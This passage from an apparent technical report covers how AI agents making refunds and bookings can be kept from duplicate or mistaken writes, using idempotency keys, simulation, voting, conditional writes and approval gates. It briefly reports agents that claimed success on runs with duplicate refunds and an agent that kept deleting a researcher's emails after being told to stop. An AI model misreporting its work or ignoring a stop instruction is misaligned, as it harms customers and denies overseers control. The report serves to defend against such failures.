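An agent can easily get the refund amount wrong without any tool rejecting it. Stripe refunds the whole payment if the software omits the amount, and otherwise expects a whole number of cents. The passenger in the example made two payments, $310 for the Friday seat and $30 for the change. An agent that selects the first payment and omits the amount refunds $310, while one that selects the second and enters "30" refunds 30 cents.

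Stripe limits the total refunds on a payment to the amount of that payment, so an agent that selects the $30 payment cannot refund more than $30, whatever amount it enters.

Stripe sends a refund only to the payment method the customer originally used, so the agent has no account number to mistype. If the card has expired, the bank that issued it usually credits the replacement card. Adyen, another payment company, can also make refunds not linked to an earlier payment, but a business needs Adyen's approval first. When a refund is linked to an earlier payment, the main risk is that the agent selects another customer's payment.

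A refund can still fail after the agent submits it and the payment processor reports success. According to Adyen's *Refund webhooks*, "success" means that the refund passed Adyen's checks and Adyen sent the request to the card network, which can in rare cases still reject or reverse it. If a Stripe refund fails, the money can take up to 30 days to come back, and the business then has to find another way to pay the customer.

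### When a business can still cancel a refund

A business usually has very little time to stop a mistaken card refund after issuing it, even though the refund typically takes about five to ten business days to appear on the customer's statement.

Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes the time for cancelling a card refund as "a very short window", without giving a length. Only some card refunds qualify, and a person has to cancel them through Stripe's website. Stripe's API reference page, *Cancel a refund*, limits cancellation by software to refunds that are waiting for the customer to do something, such as supply bank details. An AI agent using the API can therefore issue a card refund but can't cancel it, even if it notices the mistake a second later. It has to alert an employee, who may not be able to cancel the refund in time.

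A refund issued soon after a card payment can be harder to stop than one issued later. Stripe may process the early refund as a reversal, which removes the original payment from the customer's statement. Nobody can cancel a refund processed this way.

Other providers make refunds final at different points. Fintoc's *Cancel a refund* lets software cancel any refund that is still pending. According to Rebill's *Can I cancel a refund that was already processed?* (2026), no one can cancel a refund once it has gone to the bank that handles the merchant's card payments, and Rebill sends it there immediately. An agent's mistaken refund may therefore be reversible at one provider but not at another.

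After the limit, Stripe tells businesses to recover the money with a new charge, for example by sending the customer a payment link, which the customer can ignore. Of the five classes described earlier, the refund has moved from the one that staff can stop to the one that the business can recover only with the customer's help.

### Transfers that are final at once

Some payment systems have no cancellation period. On RTP, a US network for instant bank transfers, nobody can cancel, reverse or recall a payment once the network has accepted it, even if it went to the wrong recipient (The Clearing House, *Payments Pulse*, 2023). The sending bank can only request a return of the funds.

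The receiving bank normally has ten banking days to respond, and it can refuse. If it refuses, the sending bank cannot ask again about the same payment. Similarly, in Canada's new instant payment system, the sender's institution cannot cancel, revoke or amend a payment after submitting it, under Payments Canada's *RTR Rule 6*, in effect since 24 August 2026.

Because an instant transfer is final, the recipient can spend the money without worrying that the sender will take it back. But a company that lets an agent pay refunds this way has to catch every error before submission or depend on the recipient's bank to help recover the money. Credit card refunds can allow more time for checks. US law gives airlines seven business days to make an automatic refund to a credit card, so an airline could hold each one overnight for checks and still meet the deadline.

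### Comparing four wrong refunds

The cost of a mistaken refund depends partly on who benefits from it. Suppose a customer paid $310 by card and the airline owes them a $100 refund.

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | Repair | What may remain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 instead of $100 | The customer | Refund another $90 | Some time and goodwill |
| $300 instead of $100 | The company, if it audits refunds | Cancel at once, or ask the customer to pay $200 | Up to $200 |
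| $100 sent twice | The company, if it compares refunds with cases | Cancel the second, or ask for it back | Up to $100 |
| $100 to another customer | The customer who is still waiting | Pay the right customer, then try to recover the first payment | Up to $100 |

A retry can usually fix a refund that is too small, because the customer has a reason to complain and Stripe allows several refunds on one payment. Suppose customers notice 90% of these errors and the company can always pay the difference. In the earlier model, with an agent that is right 90% of the time, about 89% of the errors eventually get fixed. For refunds that are too large, suppose the company notices only 20% and recovers the money in half of those cases. The share that gets fixed then falls to about 9%.

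This difference gives a company that is unsure what it owes a reason to refund the smaller amount first. It can pay the undisputed part, have an employee review the rest and add to the refund later. But a customer who is due a full refund by law should receive it on time, and some customers who get too little will never complain.

Stripe caps total refunds at the amount of the original payment. This prevents two full refunds, but it would allow two $100 refunds on a $310 payment. If a payment was taken directly from a bank account and the customer disputes it through the bank while the company is refunding it, the customer may get the money twice, even though the agent submitted only one refund.

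### A shop that allows one change

Airlines and payment companies leave some time to undo a change, but the online shop in τ-bench allows only one attempt at some tasks. A customer can cancel or modify a pending order only once, and can return or exchange a delivered order only once.

An order can be exchanged only while its status is "delivered". A return changes the status to "return requested", so the order can no longer be exchanged. An agent that returns the wrong item therefore has no permitted way to correct the mistake, even if it notices immediately.

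An agent can therefore raise its success rate by collecting the whole request before acting, but not by checking the write more carefully afterwards. Suppose an order can be modified only once, and a customer wants a different colour of one item and a different size of another. If the agent submits the colour change first, it can no longer change the size. It should ask whether the customer wants anything else changed, then submit all the changes together.

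Yao and colleagues introduced the rule partly to simplify the tasks and tools and partly to test whether agents gather complete information before they act. A real shop could let an employee make an exception, which would restore some of the benefit of retries but take up the employee's time.

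## Repeating a request when the reply is lost

Developers use "retry" for both a new attempt, in which the agent decides again what to do, and a resend, in which software sends the same request again because no reply arrived. A new attempt can help if the first decision was wrong, though the agent may choose the wrong refund again. A resend can help if the request never reached the server, but if only the reply was lost, it may pay a correct refund twice.

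Suppose the airline owes a customer $100 out of a $310 payment. The agent submits the refund, but the connection times out before a reply arrives.

| What happened to the request | What the agent finds if it checks at once | What the customer gets after a plain resend |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the payment company | No refund | $100 |
| The company made the refund, but the reply went missing | A $100 refund | $200 |
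| The company is still processing it | No refund | $200 |

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that after a timeout, the caller can't tell whether Stripe received or carried out the request. If the caller repeats the $100 refund request, Stripe's cap on total refunds would allow the second $100.

### Why checking the record is not enough

An agent that looks for the refund before resending the request avoids a duplicate if the refund went through and only the reply was lost. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, made the services fail in chosen ways, and counted every write that took effect. When a write had gone through but the reply had not, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated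 it in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, so the agent sent the request again, and both requests took effect.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve this. An agent has to resend at some point, or it would never complete the refunds that failed. Suppose it checks for five minutes, sees no refund, and resends. If the original request takes effect after six minutes, the customer gets two refunds. The same can happen with any waiting time, unless the payment company guarantees a limit on how long a request can stay in progress.

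In tests where late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 61% to 1%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, duplicates still occurred in 16% of runs with a one-hour wait.

The strongest models duplicated a write in 13% of runs when they had no way to look it up, compared with about 30% for similar writes they could look up. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator. An agent's own report rarely reveals a duplicate. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

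### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is a unique label for one operation, which lets a server recognise a repeated request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how it works in the first version of Stripe's programming interface:

1. The caller creates a key, usually a long random string, and attaches it to the refund request.
2. Stripe starts to carry out the request and stores the resulting reply under the key.
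3. If the same request arrives again with the same key, Stripe returns the stored reply and makes no second refund.
4. If the key arrives with different details, such as $130 instead of $100, Stripe returns an error.

If the second request arrives while the first is still running, Stripe may report a conflict, and the caller should wait and resend it with the same key. The customer therefore gets $100 in all three cases in the table above.

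This protection expires, because Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old. A request that reuses a deleted key can start a new refund. In the second version of Stripe's interface, the protection lasts 30 days.

The stored reply can also be out of date. Under Amazon Web Services' guidance *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a repeated request gets the original reply even if the record has since changed. A refund can fail after the payment company reports success, so an agent that needs the refund's current status should look it up.

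Some stored replies do not show whether the request succeeded. After an internal server error, the refund may or may not have gone through, and Stripe returns the same error each time the caller resends with the same key. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured a similar problem in a system that logged an agent's actions but did not check the log against the outside service after a crash. In all 100 cases where the crash came after a write had taken effect, the system made no duplicate but could not determine whether the write had succeeded.

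### What a key cannot fix

Like other forms of idempotence, an idempotency key does not protect against a wrong decision. If the agent refunds $150 when the airline owes $100, the key prevents a retry from issuing a second refund but does not correct the amount of the first.

Suppose an agent that is right 90% of the time submits 1,000 refunds. If 1% of the requests time out and half of those have already gone through, resending the timed-out requests creates five duplicate refunds. An idempotency key would prevent these duplicates, but not the about 100 refunds that the agent got wrong. Keys therefore make it safe to resend a request after a lost reply, but they don't give the agent another chance to get a wrong refund right.

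### Why agents weaken the method

An ordinary program can store a request and resend an exact copy. An agent may instead have the model rewrite the request with a different reference number or wording, and the server will treat it as new.

This can happen after a crash. Many agent frameworks, the software developers use to build and run agents, save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier state. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's state but does not undo a payment at the bank. If the checkpoint was saved before the payment, the agent has no memory of making it and writes a new request. The new request may be worded differently from the first, even at temperature zero, because small rounding differences in the computer's calculations can change the model's text.

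Zheng and colleagues tested this with the model Qwen3-32B and simulated services. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint duplicated the write, while none of the ten runs without checkpoints did. They also surveyed 12 major frameworks and found none that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once.

An agent can also repeat a change when there has been no crash or lost reply. Some agents write short programs that make several changes. If an error stops the program halfway, the earlier changes stay in place, and rerunning the whole program can repeat them. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded runs on simulated apps, mostly for shopping, and estimated that about a quarter of recoveries from such errors did harm that remained at the end of the run. In the paper's sample, 20 of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something. The other ten deleted data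 or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, and an idempotency key offers little protection against those.

### Who should create the key?

If the model creates the key, it has to reuse that key when it resends the request. In Li's tests, where every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When the first request had a key but was still in progress, agents resent it with the same key 432 times, with no duplicates. They resent it with a different key twice, which created a duplicate both times.

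Trofimov and Novikov got a much worse result in a pilot with 17 cases and one small model. When the model rewrote its program, it gave the same operation a new identifier. Their model was weaker, and its task was harder because it had to recognise the same operation in a new program. After a checkpoint is restored, even a strong model can't copy a key that is no longer in its context.

A misleading label can also keep a model from using a valid key it has been given. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model resent the request with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time.

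Software can instead calculate the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a key that combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time. If each block lasts an hour, two separate $50 refunds to the same customer at 9:10 and 9:40 get the same key, so the customer receives only one. A refund sent at 9:59 and resent at 10:01 gets two keys, so the customer may be paid twice.

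Trofimov and Novikov found that, in their sample, keys based only on a request's content would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 runs, these keys would also have matched writes that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied.

It is safest for the company's software to create the key before the first request and save it outside the model's text. Stripe recommends saving one key per operation and using it for every resend, even after the program restarts. An airline could build the key from the support case and the refund's number within that case, so the key would not depend on the model's wording.

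This also avoids a problem with software libraries that resend requests after a timeout without telling the agent. When Li added such resends without keys, the share of runs in which every write took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Stripe's libraries can attach a key to their own resends, but if the agent later calls the refund tool again, they may create a new key unless the company's software supplies the old one.

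The software still has to determine whether a restored agent is requesting the old refund or a new one. Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible tool call and its result outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the record, focusing on the amount and recipient and ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the calls match, the software returns the recorded result without paying again. If they differ, it blocks the new call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not built the system, and the second model could misjudge whether two calls match.

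*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends logging every model output and tool response, so that software can replay the agent's earlier steps without running the model again. This makes a restored agent behave more like an ordinary program, at least until the log ends.

### Gaps in payment protocols for agents

Companies are now writing protocols that let agents pay for goods and services. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four of these protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible sequences of messages for one that breaks a stated rule. The analysis found 40 previously undocumented problems, several of which involve repeated requests.

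The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, requires an idempotency key when an agent completes a purchase through the protocol's ordinary web interface. The version for the Model Context Protocol has a field for the key but does not require it, so an agent can submit a valid purchase without one. In the formal model, repeating that request can create a second payment and a second order.

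In one draft of the Machine Payments Protocol, the server adds a charge to the customer's running total before it replies. If the reply is lost and the client resends the request, the server can count the charge twice. Jiang and colleagues also reproduced a case where a payment succeeded but the delivery failed. A client that started again paid twice, while one that requested delivery with its original proof of payment paid once.

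For each problem, they changed the model and checked that the change worked. The repair for agentic commerce makes the key mandatory, and the repair for the running total stores the key, charge and result in a single step. The findings concern the protocols' written rules, and a company's own software may already include the missing checks.

### Operations nobody listed in advance

A developer who writes a refund tool knows in advance that refunds need an idempotency key, but an agent that writes and repairs software may take actions that nobody anticipated, so no developer could have attached a key to them. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studies 147 failures on a platform where agents do this work. The platform prevented duplicates of its own recovery actions, which its developers had listed in advance, but some other effects of the agents' work had no such protection.

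In one case, an event log was outside the area that the platform cleaned between runs. The log collected 21 events over six runs of a check. A test that expected exactly one event failed because it also counted events from earlier runs. The code under test was correct, so rewriting it could not have made the test pass.

Stricter checks can also cause failures. In 12 incidents, the platform's checks blocked correct work. In the worst, an agent used 107 turns without an accepted write, because a mistaken diagnosis had led the platform to stop it from reading the faulty file. The platform also reported a blocked duplicate the same way as a stalled task. If a refund tool did this, an agent might mistake "already paid" for a refusal and look for another way to pay the customer.

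Shaikh and colleagues propose a general record of effects to catch duplicates, but they have not built it. They studied only their own platform and diagnosed the failures themselves, so the incidents show what can go wrong but not how often.

### What to do when the outcome is unknown

Liu and colleagues consider a resend justified in only two situations. Either the server guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or there is proof that the original request ended without taking effect and cannot do so later. A search that finds no refund is not such proof. Together with Stripe's advice, this suggests the following procedure for a refund:

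1. Read the record. If the refund is there, the agent should not send it again.
2. Reconcile the company's own log with the payment company's request history and notifications, which may show a refund whose reply never arrived.
3. If the outcome is still unclear and the key is still valid, resend the identical request with the same key.
4. If there was no key, it has expired, or the server keeps returning an error that leaves the outcome open, pass the case to a person. Stripe advises businesses to contact its support staff before repeating a payment they can't account for.

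Someone also has to establish whether the first request went through before the agent makes a new attempt. Suppose the agent realises after the timeout that the airline owed the customer $130 instead of $100. It should refund another $30 if the first refund went through, and the full $130 if it didn't.

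## Trying out a change before writing it

An agent can recover much of the benefit of retries by making its attempts outside the live record and changing that record only once. If it considers both Saturday and Sunday before touching the passenger's booking, it can drop Sunday without having to undo anything or ask for help. In the earlier model, this raises r, the chance of undoing a wrong attempt, to 1 and brings the cost c close to zero, but it does not change d, the chance that something reveals the error. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, raising r from 0.5 to 1 increases the final success rate from 92.3% to 94.7%, and the share of wrong first attempts that get fixed from 23% to 47%.

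Developers can simulate whole attempts, request a preview from the live system, compare several proposed writes, or check a single proposed write just before the agent sends it.

### Simulated attempts

Many tasks take several writes, and the agent's next step depends on the reply to the last one. To try out such a task without changing anything, the agent needs replies to writes that nobody has made. In Agentic World Modeling, the method that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, a language model predicts them:

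1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as moving the booking to Saturday.
2. A simulator, which is the same model with different instructions, looks up relevant facts in the live system. It can only read, and it gets at most six lookups per proposed call.
3. The simulator predicts the tool's reply. It can run a short program to calculate the reply exactly.
4. The agent continues from the predicted reply until it finishes the task.
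5. After several complete attempts, the simulator scores each one. Software carries out the attempt with the highest score in the live system and discards the rest.

After a simulated move to Saturday, the live record still shows Friday, so the simulator has to keep its own record of the change. The lookups must also leave the live system unchanged. If the flight search also holds a seat, sixteen simulated attempts could hold sixteen seats.

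Li and colleagues compare their method with SIMIA, an earlier simulator that receives a fixed description of the system and predicts the reply in a single pass. In one of their examples, the description left out the files in a folder, and SIMIA predicted that the folder was empty. A simulator that makes its own lookups can use each result to choose the next one, going from the customer to the ticket and from the ticket to the fare rule. With three such steps and ten possibilities at each, four lookups are enough, while a simulator that had to choose all its lookups in advance might need close to 1,000 to be nearly sure of including the right one.

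The table shows the share of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed when software carried out the selected attempt.

| Simulated attempts per task | Agentic World Modeling | SIMIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 46% |
| 4 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 86% | 60% |

The rise from 62% to 86% shows that the model can often recognise its better attempts, at least on these tasks, because sixteen attempts would do no better than one if the scores were uninformative.

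#### How much of the benefit simulation keeps

With only one attempt, simulating is worse than acting directly, because the simulator adds errors of its own. Li and colleagues measured this by also letting agents try out attempts in real copies of the database, which an airline could not do. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on all 164 airline and retail tasks:

| Attempts per task | Simulated | Simulated, four predictions per reply | Real copies |
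|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 74.4% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 84.1% | 90.2% |
| 16 | 78.7% | 89.0% | 94.5% |

An agent that acts once succeeds 64.0% of the time. Sixteen attempts in real copies add 30.5 percentage points, while sixteen simulated attempts add 14.6 points, about half as much. If the simulator makes four predictions of each reply and combines them, the gain rises to 25 points, about four fifths of the gain from real copies. This takes a lot of computing. If each attempt makes ten tool calls, sixteen attempts require 640 predictions, possibly while the customer waits.

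A simulator's mistakes can add up over a long task. Li and colleagues tested single predictions with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and found that 82.2% were correct on a set of office tasks and 41.1% on a set of everyday apps. They don't report this figure for τ-bench. If each prediction has an 82.2% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of getting ten in a row correct is 14%. An attempt can still succeed if the mistakes don't matter, such as when the simulator lists the right flights in the wrong order.

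#### The customer cannot be reset

In τ-bench, researchers can start a fresh conversation with the simulated customer for every attempt. Li and colleagues do not explain whether the customer's replies inside a simulated attempt come from τ-bench's customer model or from the simulator. In either case, an airline can simulate its database as often as it likes, but a real passenger would not answer the same questions sixteen times.

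This matters most when the agent needs information that only the customer has. If the agent asks during a simulated attempt whether the passenger would accept an evening flight, the simulated answer is only a guess. An airline could wait until the passenger has explained the request and then simulate the remaining steps, but the agent would have to start over if another question came up later.

An agent can also rehearse a task before the real conversation. In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play both the agent and everything the agent deals with, including the customer. The model rehearses a task, reviews how it went and writes notes, then handles the real task once using those notes. With two rehearsals, its average score on τ²-bench rose from 31.4% to 38.0%. Its score on the airline tasks rose from 38% to 42%, which is two more tasks out of 50 in a single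 run of the test. When a model without this training did the rehearsing, the average rose only to 32.2%. The rehearsals don't look up real records, so the model has to invent the bookings, and Xu and colleagues advise keeping real checks in place.

Even a good simulated customer can make a test misleading. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests. An agent that does well in simulation may therefore do worse with a real passenger who is vague or changes their mind.

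### Dry runs and quotes

In a dry run, the live system calculates what a write would do without doing it. The airline quote described earlier is one example. With a database, a developer can often make the change inside a transaction, read the result and roll the change back instead of committing it, though this may lock some records in the meantime.

A dry run is usually more accurate than a simulator because the live system applies its own rules. If the Saturday flight is full or the fare does not allow changes, the agent finds out from the same software that would handle the real write.

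But a dry run can't show which change the customer wants. A person or a check still has to compare the new date with the conversation, as with the $30 quotes for Saturday and Sunday.

Some tasks are also hard to preview because one write depends on another. Suppose a passenger wants to cancel a ticket and use the credit to pay for a new one. The airline may not be able to quote the payment because the credit does not exist yet. A simulator can predict the result, but less reliably than a quote from the airline.

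### Voting on proposed writes

Software can also run an agent several times on the same task and compare the changes it proposes before making any. Suppose an airline runs its agent five times on the same conversation. Each time, the agent reads the booking and proposes a change, which the software records but does not carry out. The agent proposes Saturday in four runs and Sunday in one, so the software submits a single change to Saturday.

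Votes are easy to count here because a booking request has fixed fields for the flight and date. Voting also needs no extra information from the customer, since all five runs use the same conversation.

If each run is right 90% of the time and the runs err independently, at least three of the five are right 99.1% of the time. The vote then prevents more than nine in ten of the wrong bookings that a single run would make.

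#### When every vote shares a misreading

Suppose the passenger contacts the airline at 12:20 a.m. on Friday and asks to fly "the day after tomorrow". The passenger hasn't gone to bed, still thinks of it as Thursday, and means Saturday. All five runs count from Friday, the date on the message, and propose Sunday, so the vote is unanimous but wrong. Another 50 runs would probably propose Sunday too.

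A vote therefore helps more when the errors are random slips in single runs than when all five runs share the same misreading. The table assumes a 10% error rate for a single run.

| Source of the errors | Right after a vote of five |
|---|---|
| Random slips only | 99.1% |
| Half random slips, half shared misreadings | 94.9% |
| Shared misreadings only | 90.0% |

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between the votes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth as

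N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five votes are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more votes never raises that number above two. As the number of runs grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer to that request, whether or not it is correct.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect verifier could have reached that score by picking the right answer each time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single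 model's 90.5%.

#### Acting only when the runs agree

Disagreement between runs can still be useful as a warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran agents repeatedly on 200 questions that required them to look up several documents. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the agents instead answered only if all three runs agreed, three of the four models answered 54% to 62% of the questions and were right on 87% to 88% of those, a gain of 6 to 14 points. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one point.

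For an airline, this would mean writing the change when the runs agree and passing the other cases to staff. At the rates Mehta found, roughly four in ten requests would go to staff, and some of the changes written would still be wrong. Matching answers were right about 88% of the time. If a model is right 80% of the time and its runs err independently, three matching answers should be right at least 98% of the time. The figure was lower partly because the runs often made the same mistake, and partly because Mehta's automatic grading marked some correct answers as wrong.

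Agreement between runs was a better warning sign than the agents' own confidence for all three models where Mehta compared them. But Mehta's agents only searched and read, so no run could affect another. An airline would have to collect all the proposed changes before making any of them.

#### Exploring by disagreement

Votes are harder to count when agents repair software, because two correct fixes can look quite different. To deal with this, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, have the model propose 16 actions at each step. While the agent is investigating the fault, software picks an action unlike its recent ones, because repetitive attempts tend to fail. The most repetitive fifth of attempts solved 5.4% of their tasks, compared with 33.8% for the least repetitive. When the agent starts to write a fix, the software favours proposals that resemble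 each other. After four complete attempts, it submits the fix that agrees most with the other three.

The software measures how similar the proposals are by which parts of the model were active as it processed each one. Companies that use a closed model over the internet usually can't see this activity. They may not lose much, because the success rate on a standard set of software faults was 48.2% with this method and 48.0% when the software compared the text of the fixes instead. Picking one of the fixes at random gave 44.9%.

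These results come from coding and may not carry over to customer service. A coding agent can edit and test files in its own copy of the code, so it can explore by making changes as well as by reading. An airline's agent can explore only by reading, and it may need a fact that the passenger hasn't mentioned.

### Checks triggered by a write

Simulating or voting on every request would be slow and take a lot of compute, and most of an agent's steps are harmless reads and messages. It takes less compute to let the agent work normally and stop it only when it is about to write.

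*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) does this only in complex conversations. After each customer message, the model labels the conversation simple or complex. A simple return or cancellation continues as usual. A request with several connected changes, or with a fallback such as "exchange it if you can, otherwise refund me", counts as complex. Once a conversation is labeled complex, it keeps that label, and the software pauses before every write.

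During the pause, the same model reconsiders the proposed write. It has to check whether all the customer's requests can still be met, whether the write would block a later step, whether every detail is correct, and whether the write follows earlier instructions that the customer hasn't withdrawn. It can then go ahead, correct the write, or ask the customer. In one airline task, the agent without these checks moved a same-day return to another date, while the agent with them kept it on the same day.

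Chen, Liu and Yu tested the method on τ²-bench. They ran every task four times and counted it as solved if at least three runs succeeded. They also marked the tasks the checks are meant to help with, where parts of the request could conflict. The last column below shows their totals minus their results for those tasks.

| Tasks and agent | Solved, tasks with conflicts | Solved, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
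| Airline, Gemini 3.5 | 9 → 13 of 20 | 25 → 26 of 30 |
| Airline, ChatGPT 5.5 | 11 → 13 of 20 | 26 → 29 of 30 |
| Retail, Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 of 61 | 30 → 29 of 53 |
| Retail, ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 of 61 | 48 → 36 of 53 |
| Retail, Gemini 3.5 with a newer simulated customer | 41 → 45 of 61 | 48 → 48 of 53 |

The tasks with conflicts improved in every row, but ChatGPT 5.5 lost 12 of the other retail tasks. This is hard to explain, because those conversations should mostly have continued as usual. The software sent none of them to the extra checks in the first retail test, and Chen and colleagues describe the routing in the other tests as similar. If so, something other than the checks, such as variation between runs, can change the result by 12 tasks, which makes gains of two to eight tasks weak evidence. If the checks did run in those conversations, they did considerable harm.

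The checks also take time. In eight retail tasks that went from failure to success, the average conversation grew from 36 to 74 seconds and the number of tool calls doubled. The customer would notice this delay, though it is much less harmful than a wrong booking.

The same model proposes and reconsiders the write, so it may repeat its mistake. It would probably approve the Sunday booking for the passenger who wrote after midnight, because the message is still dated Friday.

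#### Checking commands with ordinary code

Ordinary code can check a write without a model reviewing it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes such a check for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It tests whether the command follows the shell's grammar, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, the check caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. When it let through one type of option that it could not judge reliably, wrong rejections fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many invalid commands.

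Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, a far higher share than a good agent would produce. If only 100 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the original check would flag about 96 of those and 90 valid ones, so nearly half its alarms would be false. The checks for grammar and missing programs never rejected a valid command, and they caught half the errors. A developer could therefore let these two checks block commands and use the options check only to give warnings.

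*StateMirror* (2026) describes a similar check for coding agents. The check compares the assumptions behind a tool call with the actual state of the system. For example, it can detect that a test file named in a command does not exist.

These high detection rates are unlikely to carry over to customer service, because a booking for Sunday breaks no rule. Althoubi says that the check does not judge whether the intended change is the right one.

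A related result on code edits may be more useful to an airline. When an agent specified an edit by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit corrupted 99.1% of files without any error message. Edits either worked or failed with an error when the agent quoted the exact text to replace and the software refused unclear matches. Similarly, an agent that books "option 2" from a list of flights may get the wrong flight if the list has changed. If it names the flight number and date, the worst likely result is an error.

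### When the record changes before the write

A trial shows what a write would have done when the trial ran. Another customer may take the last Saturday seat while the agent simulates, votes or checks, and a longer trial makes this more likely.

Rechecking the record just before the write does not guarantee that the write is safe, because the record can change between the two. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a PostgreSQL database and operations such as restarting a job or granting someone access. They had another program change the data at the worst possible moment. A check followed by a separate write led to an unsafe change in 45.5% of trials, the same share as with no check.

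The solution is to make the check part of the write, as in the conditional undo described earlier. One condition uses a version number that goes up whenever anyone edits the record. If the number has changed since the agent read the record, the database rejects the write. This prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, but it also blocked the write after 80% of the harmless changes. For example, an airline that used it might refuse to move a passenger to Saturday because someone had just updated the passenger's meal preference.

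Software can instead make a write conditional on the facts that matter. In the running example, it would request moving the passenger to Saturday only if the booking is still for Friday, a seat is free and the price is still $340. In the tests, these conditions blocked none of the writes that were still safe. They stopped every danger they covered, but none of the five that the researchers had deliberately left out.

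The company's software should record the version number, because a model may copy it incorrectly. One small model gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. When the database relied on the numbers the models supplied, 4.9% of all decisions led to an unsafe write. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the software kept the number itself.

If the condition fails, the record stays as it was and the agent can go back to planning with the new facts. A failed conditional write therefore does little more harm than a failed draft. But this works only for facts that the database can check as it writes. Suppose a passenger wants to change a flight only if a hotel can also change the room. The airline's database can't check the hotel's records, so the agent has to make one of the changes before it knows whether the other will succeed.

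## Human approval and oversight of writes

An approval gate is software that holds a write until a person allows it. If an employee rejects the Sunday booking, the passenger still has the Friday seat and the agent can try again with nothing to undo. Like a trial before the write, a gate raises r, the chance of undoing a wrong attempt, to 1. How much of the benefit of retries the gate preserves then depends on d, the chance that the employee notices the error.

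Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review for the wide adoption of coding assistants, even though the assistants are not fully reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful with a reviewer but unacceptable without one.

### Why a stop button is not enough

Reviewing a write afterwards helps only if someone can still repair the damage. If an agent emails one customer's itinerary to another, an employee who reads the log that evening can apologise but can't undo the disclosure.

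A stop button has the same limit. Suppose an agent is working through 200 refunds, one every ten seconds, and an employee notices after five minutes that the amounts are wrong. Stopping the agent prevents 170 wrong refunds, but the first 30 have already gone out.

A stop button also has to work without the model's cooperation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued when told to stop. The model receives such instructions as text and may not follow them. A gate is code between the model and the tool, so a write can't happen until the gate passes it on.

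### What customers and staff can each catch

A company may need approval from both the customer, who knows what they asked for, and an employee, who knows what the company allows, because each will miss errors that the other can catch.

| Proposed write | Customer asked to confirm | Employee asked to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday instead of Saturday | Likely to object, if the message shows the date | Has to compare the request with the conversation |
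| Cancelling a ticket against the airline's policy | Has no reason to object | Can refuse |
| A $300 refund instead of $30 | May notice and say nothing | Can refuse after working out the amount |

A high τ-bench score is no evidence that an agent asks the customer, because an agent that skips the confirmation can still pass.

The software should generate the confirmation message from the request it is holding. If the agent writes the message itself, it can tell the passenger "Saturday" while the request contains Sunday's date.

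### Choosing which writes should wait

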